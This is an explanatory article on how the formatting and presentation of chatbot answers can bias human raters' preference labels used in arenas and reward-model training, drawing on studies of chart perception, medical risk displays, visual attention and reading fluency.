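# How the presentation of AI answers biases human raters

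## From a model's answer to a preference label

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Developers have no formula for measuring how good a reply is, so they ask people. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and either picks one or declares a tie. The record of that decision is called a preference label. Public comparison sites, known as arenas, use these labels to rank chatbots. AI companies also use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Those scores then guide the training of the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

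Raters see an answer's presentation along with its content. Presentation includes the answer's length, any headings, bold type or citations, its position on the left or right of the screen, and how quickly it loads. Any of these can change which answer a rater picks. The effects of small changes to the rating screen are poorly understood, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the design of such interfaces as "more of an art than a science".

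### What the model writes and what the rater sees

A language model produces a string of characters. It cannot make a letter bold; it can only put marks around a word that ask other software to do so. The usual marks are those of Markdown, a plain-text format that John Gruber developed in 2004 with Aaron Swartz, borrowing from the habits of people who wrote email. Suppose someone asks how to store fresh basil, and the model writes this:

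```
To keep fresh basil for a week:

1. Trim the stems.
2. Stand them in a glass of water.
3. Leave the glass **out of the fridge**: cold blackens the leaves.
```

An interface that understands Markdown shows the rater this:

> To keep fresh basil for a week:
>
> 1. Trim the stems.
> 2. Stand them in a glass of water.
> 3. Leave the glass **out of the fridge**, because cold blackens the leaves.

The model could also have given the same advice as plain prose:

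> Fresh basil keeps for a week in a glass of water if you trim the stems and leave the glass out of the fridge, because cold blackens the leaves.

The first two versions contain the same model output. They look different only because, in one of them, the interface removes the asterisks, bolds the text between them and indents the list, a step called rendering. The prose version differs because the model itself wrote no numerals, asterisks or line breaks. An answer's format is the visible structure that the model writes into it.

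The same Markdown document can look different on two systems because Gruber's description of Markdown left parts of the syntax ambiguous, according to CommonMark, a project that wrote a stricter specification. Markdown has no syntax errors, so the people running a system may not notice the difference for some time. The appearance of formulas also depends on the system. Models usually write them in LaTeX, a typesetting code that is hard to read unrendered. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward systems, rendered LaTeX on its annotation page so that annotators could read the mathematics more easily.

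An answer's format depends on how the model is accessed and instructed, as well as on the model itself. Developers can use a model through an API, which connects it to other software. OpenAI's prompting guide for its 2025 model GPT-5, quoted in the developer-forum post *FYI*, explains that the model did not use Markdown in the API by default, because some applications cannot render it. A line or two of instruction was usually enough to make the model use it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps begin each conversation with instructions that encourage, among other things, Markdown for code, and that these instructions do not apply to the API. A project that collects answers through an API may therefore show its raters a format that app users would not see.

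### From a choice to a stored label

In Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in 2024, a user types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The user may continue the conversation, then votes for one model or declares a tie, and only then learns which models they were. The public data has one row for each turn of a conversation, with a field for any choice the user made at that turn.

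In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from the site and found that in 11.2 percent of cases the conversation had continued after the vote. In those cases, measuring length or counting bold phrases over the whole stored conversation would include text that the voter had not yet seen. The researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood at the moment of the vote. They also removed passages of the model's hidden reasoning that some records had mixed in with the answer.

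Paid raters often do more than pick the better answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the rater to lean one way. Some projects also collect scores for each answer separately. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first scored each answer for qualities such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compared the answers side by side. Most of this detail is lost before training, because common practice is to reduce the comparison to one chosen and one rejected answer.

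The preference label records a relative judgment. Lambert points out that the chosen answer was better than the alternative on the screen, but both may have been wrong. The label also doesn't record the rater's reason, so a vote for the basil list looks the same in the data whether the rater valued the advice, found the steps handy or just liked the look of it.

### From labels to scores

To get from single choices to scores, both arenas and reward models mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every competitor a strength p greater than zero, and A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength, pA / (pA + pB). If each strength is written as p = e^β, then β can be any number, positive or negative, and dividing above and below by e^βA gives

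P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability, which is one half when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

Results in this field are usually given as odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats B are e^(βA − βB), where βA and βB are their scores. If chatbot A scores 1.2 and chatbot B scores 0.5, the gap is 0.7 and the odds are e^0.7, or about 2.01, which is roughly two to one. A's probability of winning is 2.01 / 3.01, or about 67 percent. Arenas tend to rescale scores so that a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds, which puts A about 122 points ahead of B.

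A percentage change in odds is easy to misread. If a feature raises an answer's odds of winning by 11 percent, its chance of winning an even match rises from 50 percent to 52.6 percent, not to 61 percent.

An arena needs one β for each chatbot. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has ever compared, so it replaces β with a function r(x, y) that computes a score from the text of the prompt x and the answer y. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the book, describes the usual construction: a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number once the model has processed the whole answer. For a chosen answer yc and a rejected answer yr, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the rater's choice as σ(r(x, yc) − r(x, yr)). Training should make the choices that raters really made as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm lets the contributions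 of many labels add up, and a minus sign turns the quantity into something to minimize:

loss = −log σ(r(x, yc) − r(x, yr)).

With the earlier scores of 1.2 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.40. If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.10. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger when the rejected answer had the higher score.

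This loss does not take into account why the rater chose an answer. A reward model typically processes the raw characters, not the rendered page. The one in *TIGER* (2026), which scores research ideas, takes in plain text with a double hash mark before each section title, where a person viewing the rendered page would see a large heading. If answers with asterisks around key phrases win more often than equally good answers without them, a model that gives extra points for asterisks will have a lower loss. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward models do learn format preferences from labels in this way, and that later training can amplify them. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the single score has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and even the interface that the annotator used.

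### When a presentation effect is a bias

A presentation effect is a change in labels caused by presentation. The term covers both welcome and unwelcome changes, and two cases show why it should.

In the first, a rater compares two versions of a bread recipe with the same ingredients, times and temperatures. One version is a single paragraph and the other has eight numbered steps. The rater picks the numbered one. Presentation caused that choice, since nothing else differed, but the rater has a good reason for it, because numbered steps make it easier for a cook to find their place again after looking away. Zilinskas and colleagues cite broader evidence that such aids work, a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved, on average, what learners remembered and could apply.

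The second case is an arithmetic problem: a jacket costs 80 euros after a 20 percent discount, so what did it cost before? One answer reads "Add the 20 percent back: 80 × 1.20 = **96 euros**." The other, which has no formatting, is that 80 is four fifths of the old price, which was therefore 100 euros. The first answer is wrong because the discount was 20 percent of the old price, not of 80. But the mistake is in the unbolded text, and the bold draws attention away from it to a figure that looks final. A rater in a hurry may pick this answer, but might have caught the error without the bold.

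Both cases are presentation effects, but only the jacket case is presentation bias. A presentation effect is a bias when the labeling project's own definition of quality does not justify it. Any sensible definition ranks a correct price above a well-displayed one. In the recipe case, being easy to use in a kitchen is part of the answer's quality.

Under this definition, whether a presentation effect is a bias depends, by design, on the project. If another team asks raters only which of the same two recipes has the more accurate baking times, the numbered steps' influence on raters is a bias, because the times are identical. It is also a bias for a team building a voice assistant, whose users will never see the numbers on a page. A team that has not written down what it means by quality cannot tell which presentation effects are biases.

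One small study shows how hard it is to tell bias from a real gain in readability using votes alone. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with equivalent content, one in Markdown and one in prose. They chose Markdown 57 percent of the time and agreed with each other on only 53 percent of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Four of five LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of people, chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators did. The paper classes that excess as bias and allows that the fifth judge, which stayed close to the human rate, may have responded to a real gain in readability. However, sixty human verdicts are too few to distinguish 57 percent from 50. The human rate is also a questionable standard, since a judge that matches it would share the annotators' bias if they favored Markdown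 because they were skimming.

### Why a correlation between format and votes is not enough

Presentation effects are hard to isolate in existing votes. In one set of about 50,000 arena votes, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Voters may have liked the length itself, or they may equally have liked better explanations that took more words to give.

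A hypothetical arena with two chatbots shows how misleading such a correlation can be. The stronger chatbot wins 70 percent of the votes, purely because it is more accurate. It also happens to use bold in 90 percent of its answers, while the weaker one uses it in 10 percent, in both cases independently of the question. When exactly one of the two answers has bold, that answer comes from the stronger chatbot nearly 99 percent of the time. Bold answers therefore win about 70 percent of these votes, even though the voters ignore bold.

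Real data shows something similar. In the Compar:IA votes, when Zilinskas and colleagues ignored which model had written each answer, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 29.1 percent higher odds of winning. When they accounted for the model, the figure fell to 11.0 percent. Much of the first figure therefore arose because models that present answers differently also win at different rates.

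The remaining 11 percent is still only an association. A single model may use more bold on questions it can answer well and less when it refuses or rambles, and accounting for the model's identity doesn't correct for this. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their data is consistent with bold swaying voters regardless of content, but also with clear structure accompanying better answers. Style control, which arenas use to take format and length out of their rankings, would remove a bias in the first case and useful information about quality in the second.

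The causal question is whether the vote would have changed if the same answer had appeared without the bold and with everything else unchanged. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of a feature on a reward model's score in this way, as the average difference in score between two versions of an answer that are identical apart from the feature. To test simple comparisons of average scores, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had a reward model score all the reviews. An opening vowel should not itself affect the score, but the simple comparison made it look harmful, and more so the more typos they added. When they used rewritten answers to estimate the effect of length on several leading reward models, it was much smaller than simple averages had suggested. They concluded that the well-known "length bias" of reward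 models may be mainly an artifact of how people had measured it.

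## What experiments on graphs and risk displays found

Long before chatbots existed, researchers in graphical perception and risk communication tested whether people judge the same content differently when it is displayed differently. They showed people identical numbers, in charts or medical statistics, in two or more displays and compared the responses. The causal question about bold text calls for the same kind of test. Graphical perception researchers study how people read values off a graph, and they usually measure accuracy. Risk communication researchers study how people understand and react to probabilities, such as a 2 percent chance of a stroke. They measure accuracy too, but also worry, treatment choices and how much people like the display.

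### Reading a value off a graph

In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) called graph design "largely unscientific" and set out to find which graphs people read most accurately. They proposed that people read a graph by making a few elementary visual judgments. In an ordinary bar chart, all the bars stand on one baseline, so the reader compares the positions of their tops along a common scale. In a stacked bar chart, the upper segments start at different heights, so the reader has to compare their lengths. Readers mainly judge angles in pie charts, and they judge areas in charts made of differently sized circles.

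Before testing anything, they proposed an order from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and color saturation

Part of the reasoning came from a law of psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perceived ones. The law is p = k·a^α, where a is an object's actual size, p is its perceived size, and k and α are constants. For lengths, α is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long. For areas, α tends to be lower. If it were 0.7, a circle with twice the area would look only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as large.

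To test the top of the ranking, Cleveland and McGill gave 55 people packets of 50 bar charts, each with two bars or segments marked by dots. Participants noted which of the two was smaller and estimated at a glance what percentage it was of the larger. The charts showed the same ten pairs of values in five arrangements, three that required judging position and two that required judging length. In another experiment, 54 people made similar estimates from pie charts and bar charts of the same numbers.

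Since the researchers knew the true percentage, they could compute an error for every answer. They scored it as

log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8).

The 1/8 keeps the logarithm finite when someone is exactly right. Except for very small errors, a score one unit higher means an error about twice as large. Average scores for length were 0.51 to 1.32 units worse than for position, depending on the arrangements compared, so the errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. Angle errors were 1.96 times as large as position errors. Errors of about 16 percentage points or more were 5.3 times as frequent for length as for position, and 7.3 times as frequent for angle.

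Two years later, Cleveland and McGill tested judgments of area in *An experiment in graphical perception*, in which 127 people made 210 judgments each. People were again most accurate at judging position, followed by length, then angle and slope, with area last. Accuracy fell when the objects being compared were farther apart, most clearly for areas. Errors on areas also grew during the session, presumably because these judgments were the hardest. High school students, college students and technical professionals were about equally accurate, so training did not reduce errors.

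The 1984 paper also gives a small example of how a display can make a difference easier to see without changing the data. Two separate bars of nearly the same height are hard to tell apart. If each has an identical frame around it, the difference becomes obvious in the empty space above the bars. The explanation is Weber's law, by which the smallest difference people can detect is proportional to the size of what they are looking at. If the bars fill 90 and 92 percent of their frames, their heights differ by about 2 percent, but the gaps above them, 10 and 8 percent of the frames, differ by a fifth.

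### How far the ranking holds

In 2010 Heer and Bostock repeated the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and extended it to nine types of chart. Davis, Pu and colleagues later ran their own version and compared all three sets of results in *The Risks of Ranking*. For ordinary bar charts, the average errors were essentially identical in all three. Workers using their own screens had reproduced the results from stapled paper packets, which is encouraging for anyone who collects judgments online. Bar charts were also the most accurate every time. Pie charts, stacked bars and bubble charts came next, so close together that Davis and colleagues saw little reason to rank any of them firmly second.

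But they were mainly interested in how far individuals depart from the average. Each of 109 people made 1,200 judgments, with 15 repetitions of 20 ratios on four chart types, which was enough to estimate a separate ranking of the charts for each person. Between 20 and 25 percent of them consistently did better with a chart other than the bar chart. Fewer than 40 percent could be expected to share the textbook order of bars first and pies second. The expected difference between two people was 1.5 to 3 percentage points of error, larger than the 1 to 1.5 points that separated the three weaker chart types. Only 118 of the 200 people who started the experiment finished it, so the sample may lean toward unusually patient people, but patience alone seems unlikely to explain why different people did best with different charts.

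Changing the task changed the ranking more. People more often need to remember several values from a chart while they look at something else than to work out what percentage one bar is of another. McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore tested memory in *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*. Students saw a chart for three quarters of a second, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then redrew the chart with a mouse. The charts contained two, four or eight marks and represented values in six ways, including bars, lines, circles of different areas and squares of different brightness.

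In the data from 49 students, the classic ranking of chart types did not hold even with two marks, and the order changed again with four and eight. Line charts did badly, although they rely on position and should have done well. McColeman and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly due to their method, in which participants always dragged the marks up from zero. The number of marks and the size of the values mattered about ten times as much as the type of chart, an effect the method is less likely to explain. They estimated that a typical participant had a 92 percent chance of being less biased with two marks than with eight. With four marks, a single answer had only a 50 to 56 percent chance of being closer to the truth with one chart type than with the next one down the new ranking.

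Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, asked how much of the old ranking came from the charts themselves. They removed the axes, gridlines, labels and neighboring marks, which they call chart scaffolding, and showed participants a single mark in an empty frame, such as a tilted line whose angle they had to estimate. Among 105 online participants, the typical error was about 9 points on a 100-point scale for a position marked on a line, 11 for a length and 19 for an area. The typical error for tilt was also about 9 points, although people had judged angle much less accurately than position in the chart experiments.

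Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a pie slice's area and arc length compete with its angle for the reader's attention. Another of their tests fits this account. When they varied area at random and asked only about tilt, the typical error rose from about 9 points to 27, roughly what guessing would produce. Participants knew that area was irrelevant but could not ignore it. Varying a line's color, by contrast, hardly affected how well people judged its length.

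The errors on area were also systematic, because people seem to judge a square by the length of its side. A square with a quarter of the maximum area therefore looks about half as large as the maximum. When Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a power law, the typical error for area fell from 19 points to about 9, so most of the error was a shared distortion rather than carelessness. The same correction did little for brightness, where the errors had no such simple pattern.

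In a detection test, participants saw a group of marks for a tenth of a second and reported whether one of them was different. They caught differences in area more often than differences in any other property, though Lee and colleagues warn that other cues in the images may have helped. A property can have high salience, meaning that it stands out and draws the eye, and still be among the hardest to read correctly. Each person made only two accuracy judgments and three detection judgments per property, so these figures describe the group and are weak evidence about any individual.

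### Displays of medical risk

A 12 percent risk feels different from a risk of 120 in 1,000, although the two are equal. During the first summer of the pandemic, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 2021) showed 700 people in the United Kingdom five hypothetical risks of dying from the disease, from 0.1 to 20 percent. Some participants saw percentages and others saw frequencies out of 1,000. They rated each risk on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk".

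When the number was shown alone, people rated the frequency as riskier than the equivalent percentage at all five risk levels. The effect was modest, with format accounting for about 4.5 percent of the variation in ratings, and it weakened when people had more information. When they also saw the risks of average men of various ages, a reliable difference remained only at the 1 percent level. When they read a description of the person at risk, the overall difference between the formats was no longer detectable. The descriptions themselves strongly affected ratings. In a condition with deliberately mismatched descriptions, participants rated a 0.1 percent risk for an 85-year-old with diabetes and a heart condition above a 20 percent risk for a healthy 30-year-old.

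Freeman and colleagues showed that the format changed people's judgments, but they could not show which group judged better because the slider has no correct setting. They therefore recommend using mainly percentages and adding a frequency for balance, because it gives a contrasting impression.

Another choice is whether to show the people who come to no harm. Suppose drug A injures 2 people in 1,000 and drug B injures 1. If a graph shows only the injured, A's bar is twice as tall as B's. If it also shows the 998 and 999 people who were unharmed, the two drugs look the same. Both graphs are accurate, but *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* (Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier research indicating that people who see only the injured get an inflated sense of the risk.

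The usual remedy is an icon array, a grid of perhaps 100 small figures or blocks in which color marks the people affected. Because the grid includes everyone, readers see those affected as a share of the whole. Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues (2012), in *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks*, note that such displays appear to be better understood and may especially help people who are less comfortable with numbers. Their experiment tested whether animation would improve them further.

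Researchers asked 4,198 Americans to imagine choosing between two equally effective treatments for thyroid cancer. Both caused fatigue in 11 percent of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16 percent and the other in 14 percent, which made the second slightly better. Each participant saw one of ten icon arrays. Some grouped the colored icons at the bottom of the grid, while others scattered them to show that nobody knows which patients will be affected. Eight of the ten were animated, with icons appearing one by one, shuffling around or settling into a group.

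No animated version did significantly better than the plain, static group of icons on any measure, and several did worse. The table shows results for five of the ten displays among the half of participants who were more comfortable with numbers.

| Display | Chose the better treatment | Average rating of the display (0–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped icons, static | 84.8% | 7.24 |
| Grouped icons, appearing one at a time | 86.3% | 6.98 |
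| Scattered icons that shuffle, then settle into a group | 82.9% | 6.08 |
| Scattered icons, static | 76.6% | 5.07 |
| Scattered icons that shuffle when the user presses a button | 67.6% | 4.77 |

The less numerate half chose the better treatment about 75 percent of the time, with no significant differences between displays. But fewer of them could say which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems when the icons shuffled at the press of a button (34.6 percent) than when they saw a static group of icons (46.9 percent). Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suspect that numerate people normally count the icons, and that the movement stopped them from counting. They also point out that two animations running side by side may be harder to follow than one.

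### Liking a display and understanding it

In the thyroid experiment, people mostly liked the displays that worked well for them, so asking participants for their favorite would have identified a good one. In a trial by Scalia and colleagues, asking that question would have been misleading.

The 407 online participants read about three treatments for a blocked artery in the neck: surgery, a stent or medication. Half of them had answered every question correctly on a test of handling numbers and graphs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either an icon array or a bar graph of the chances of a major stroke or death within five years. They then asked three questions to measure understanding, such as which treatment carried the highest chance of a major stroke. Of the people shown the icon array, 61 percent answered all three correctly, compared with 59 percent of those shown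 the bar graph. Afterwards everyone saw both displays and picked one. The bar graph was the choice of 66 percent, and 88 percent of the people who chose it said they did so because it was easier to read and understand.

People clearly preferred the bar graph and said it was easier to understand, but being assigned it did not measurably improve their understanding of the risks. The trial could have missed a moderate difference. With about 200 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point advantage for the bars to a 12-point advantage for the icons. People who preferred bars tended to score higher, but that is a difference between people and doesn't show that the bar graph helped them.

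The comprehension questions also didn't test whether readers understood how large the risks were. Readers were asked which treatment was riskiest or safest, which they could answer just by comparing the bars. The bar graph left out people who neither had a stroke nor died, and a third of those who preferred the icon array said it was more informative because it included this group. If leaving them out had made the risks feel larger than they were, these three questions would not have revealed it.

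The display people prefer, the one they find easiest and the one they read most accurately can all be different, although none of these experiments found a different display for each. In Scalia and colleagues' trial, people preferred the displays they found easier to use, but did not read them more accurately. In the thyroid experiment, participants gave much lower ratings to the icons that shuffled and then settled than to the static group, but did about equally well with both. Preference and comprehension can also agree. Scalia and colleagues cite a survey of people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes, in which bar graphs beat icon arrays on both.

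Persuasiveness is another measure, and it need not agree with the others. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* (Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies on communicating the risk of heart disease and found that strategies using medical imaging of a person's own heart or arteries changed behavior the most. A scan may get someone to stop smoking without teaching them their percentage risk.

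For preference labels, the most useful result in this literature is that the format people like best, the one they find easiest to read and the one they understand most accurately can differ. Suppose three versions of the same instructions for taking an antibiotic differ only in format. Raters might like a table best and say that a short list was the easiest to read, but make the fewest dosing mistakes after reading a plain paragraph. The label would record only that they preferred the table. If the goal is answers that people can follow correctly, that is the wrong measurement. Asking raters which version was clearest would not fix the problem, since people in Scalia and colleagues' trial sincerely gave clarity as the reason for their preference.

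### What carries over to text answers

Some of these findings apply directly to chatbot answers. Freeman and colleagues presented frequencies and percentages in ordinary sentences, and a model answering a medical question has to choose between the two. Two answers that give the same risk, one as 5 percent and the other as 50 in 1,000, may leave raters with different impressions of how serious the problem is. The findings on charts apply to answers that contain charts. They also bear on an answer that lists a drug's side effects without saying how many patients have none, because it omits the same information as the graph that leaves out the people who were not harmed.

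Other findings suggest hypotheses about text, but none of these experiments tested them on paragraphs of prose. Freeman and colleagues found that format mattered most when people had little other information, which suggests that raters who know nothing about a topic might rely more on an answer's appearance. McColeman and colleagues found that the amount of material mattered more than how it was displayed. If the same is true of text, whether raters compare two short answers or two long ones could matter more than whether either has headings. The individual differences that Davis and colleagues measured suggest that an average presentation effect could hide groups of raters whom the same format influences in opposite directions.

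The ranking of position, length, angle and area does not transfer to AI answers. "Position" in that ranking means a mark's place along a scale, not whether an answer appears on the left or right of the screen. There is also no reason to expect a similar fixed order for bold text, lists and tables, since the original order changed when the task changed. Information is also harder to hold constant in text. A bar chart and a pie chart can show the same five numbers, but turning a paragraph into a list usually removes words such as "because" and "unless", which carry part of the argument.

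The largest obstacle is that most preference labels have no correct value to compare them with, whereas Cleveland and McGill could subtract the true percentage from every answer. With such labels, as with Freeman and colleagues' slider, researchers can tell that a format changed people's judgment, but not whether it misled or helped them.

Some prompts have a correct answer. For the question about the discounted jacket, a project could show one group of raters the two answers with the bold type and another group the same answers without it, then count how often each group picked the correct one. This wouldn't work for a request such as how to decline a wedding invitation, which has no single correct answer. The project could still ask raters a factual question about what they had read, but a correct reply would show only that they had understood the answer, and a clear answer can still be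 bad advice.

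## How salience and ease of reading affect choice

The experiments on charts and medical risks showed that a display can change a judgment, but most could not show how. Psychologists have studied two mechanisms, attention and ease of reading, that might also affect a rater comparing two answers. Bold text or a large heading may draw the rater's eye to one answer, and the extra time spent looking at it may make the rater more likely to choose it. People may also take the ease of reading a sentence as a sign that it is true. Attention has stronger experimental support, although nearly all of that support comes from choices between snacks, pictures and simple shapes.

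### How looking could influence a choice

People look more at things that stand out. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combined 122 eye-tracking results and found that visual factors, such as an option's salience, size and position, influenced where people looked at least as much as their preferences did.

*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) proposed the attentional drift diffusion model to explain how looking might then affect the choice. The researchers tested the model on 39 people, who rated 70 snacks and then chose between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

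The model treats a decision as a running tally, x, that starts at zero. If the tally reaches +1, the person picks the item on the left, and if it reaches −1, the item on the right. Every millisecond it moves a little, by an amount that depends on where the person is looking:

looking left: x(t) = x(t−1) + d(L − θR) + noise

looking right: x(t) = x(t−1) + d(θL − R) + noise

L and R are the values of the two items to that person, and d sets the speed. The important term is θ, which multiplies the value of whichever item the person is not looking at. It ranges from 0, where that item counts for nothing, to 1, where looking makes no difference. The best fit to the group's choices was θ = 0.3 and d = 0.0002, with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 every millisecond.

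The table uses these figures to show how far the tally would move in 1.2 seconds without noise for three pairs of items. It compares a person who divides the time equally between the two items with one who gives the left item three quarters of it.

| Value of left and right items | 600 ms on each | 900 ms left, 300 ms right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | +0.42 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.16 | +0.31 |
| 2 and 8 | −0.94 | −0.52 |

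When the items are equal, the extra looking moves the tally toward the left one. It also puts the slightly worse item ahead in the second pair, but not the much worse item in the third. Noise alone typically moves the tally by about 0.69 over 1.2 seconds, so looking time changes the probability of each choice but does not determine which item is chosen.

Under the model, extra attention should help an option that people like and hurt one that they dislike. If both items are unpleasant, each with a value of −5, the tally moves away from the one the person is looking at.

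The snack data fitted the model well in several respects. For a given difference in ratings, people more often chose the item they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last. People who tended to look left first also tended to choose the left item. But participants decided where to look, and Krajbich and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not establish that looking caused the choices.

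### Experiments that controlled attention

To test whether looking at an item longer makes people more likely to choose it, experimenters have to control how long people look. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* (Bault and Rusconi, 2020) describes experiments in which people saw one option for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. Longer exposure raised an item's chance of being chosen by 6 to 11 percentage points, for both foods and art posters. The experimenters also offered foods that most people find unappealing, such as Spam. Among foods that participants disliked, longer exposure lowered the chance by 7 percentage points, as the model predicts. This reversal is hard to explain as participants guessing what the experimenter wanted.

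Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, steered people's eyes less openly. Twenty participants judged which of two tilted lines was closer to a target angle. In each trial, the computer secretly favored one line and asked for a decision only after the person had looked at that line for at least 800 milliseconds and at the other for at least 200. When the two lines were equally close to the target, favoring the left line rather than the right raised the share of left choices by 14 percentage points. The researchers discarded the 24 percent of trials in which people did not reach both minimum viewing times within three seconds. People with a firm early opinion may be overrepresented in those trials, though the researchers report that excluding the trials did not change the results qualitatively.

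Across many such experiments the effect is smaller. Bhatnagar and Orquin's *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2020) combined 18 articles and found that people chose the option favored by the attention manipulation 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the 2022 journal version, the figure was 54.1 percent when experimenters controlled total exposure time, 53.2 percent when they controlled which option people saw last, and 50.7 percent when they controlled only which option people looked at first. The 50.7 percent result was not distinguishable from chance. If the same holds for AI answers, a heading that draws a rater's first glance would do little to get its answer chosen unless it also kept the rater looking at the answer.

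### Salience under time pressure

Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2012), in *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, tested how visual salience affects choice. Seven people ranked 15 snacks, then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them on a crowded screen. In every trial, the researchers made one snack stand out by dimming everything else to 65 percent brightness. The display lasted 70 to 500 milliseconds, and people chose by moving their eyes toward the snack they wanted.

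At exposures under 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced choices more than people's rankings of the snacks did. With longer exposures the rankings mattered more, though brightness still had a detectable effect at half a second. Brightness mattered most when a person liked the two snacks about equally. In those trials, people chose the brighter snack at least 40 percent of the time even when they had ranked it lower. Some of those choices were probably ordinary mistakes, but the number can't be estimated because the experiment had no trials in which the snacks were equally bright.

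Distraction prolonged the effect. When five people had to keep a running count while choosing, their rankings did not clearly outweigh brightness until the display lasted 1.5 seconds. They chose by moving their eyes, which a bright object can attract whether or not a person wants the object, so they repeated the task with arrow keys. The bias remained, although preference took over sooner, at one second.

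These thresholds do not carry over to raters, because people choose snacks in a second or two, while two typical arena answers take about a minute and a half to read. Raters might still follow the same pattern, giving appearance more weight when they have little time, are distracted or see little difference between the options. Those who work quickly through pairs of similar answers meet two of these conditions, and some may also be distracted.

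Salience can also affect how people use text. In *When information security depends on font size*, Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022) put warnings about tracking into a website's cookie banners and varied the threat and the type size. Among 1,486 participants, more conspicuous warnings raised the proportion who protected themselves by roughly 65 percent. The large type emphasized a reason for choosing, unlike the bright display, which emphasized one of the options. Bold text in an answer can emphasize a reason by directing a rater to the sentence that matters, or it can emphasize an option by just making one answer look livelier than the other.

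### Looking as a result of choosing

People may also look longer at an option because they already prefer it. Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, tracked the gaze of 21 students as they chose between pairs of faces. Students looked at the first face for about as long whether or not they later chose it, but they looked at the second face longer if they were going to choose it. This difference appeared only once they could compare the two faces, which suggests that their gaze was following a preference as it formed.

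Where people look also depends on the question they are answering. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry people to pick the snack they wanted in some trials and the one they wanted to avoid in others. People looked longer at the snack they were about to select, even when they were rejecting it. This is some evidence against the idea that looking at something makes it more appealing. A rater asked which answer is worse might likewise spend longer on the one they pick.

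The most serious challenge to the model comes partly from one of its creators. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalyzed several sets of snack data and tested two of the model's predictions. Because the model multiplies value by attention, the last look should matter more when both snacks are highly valued. It did not in any of the four data sets they examined. The model also implies that people who pick the snack they had rated lower should have looked at it for an especially long time, but they had not.

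Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people often make up their minds, look at the option they have chosen and only then press the key. This would explain why the last look so often matches the choice. It does not fully explain why people also spend more total time looking at the option they choose, and the researchers conclude that gaze reflects processes both before and after the decision. Together with the controlled experiments, this suggests that attention has a real but small effect on choice, which ordinary gaze data exaggerate. If a project finds that its raters spend longer on the answers they choose, that alone does not show a presentation bias.

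### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. The color was unrelated to whether a statement was true, but people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level.

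Later work narrowed the claim that statements seem truer when they are easier to read. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth*, found that people judged high-contrast statements truer when the statements before them had lower contrast. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, found that visual ease affected judgments of beauty more than judgments of truth. On this evidence, a crisp layout may do more to make an answer look attractive than to make it seem correct.

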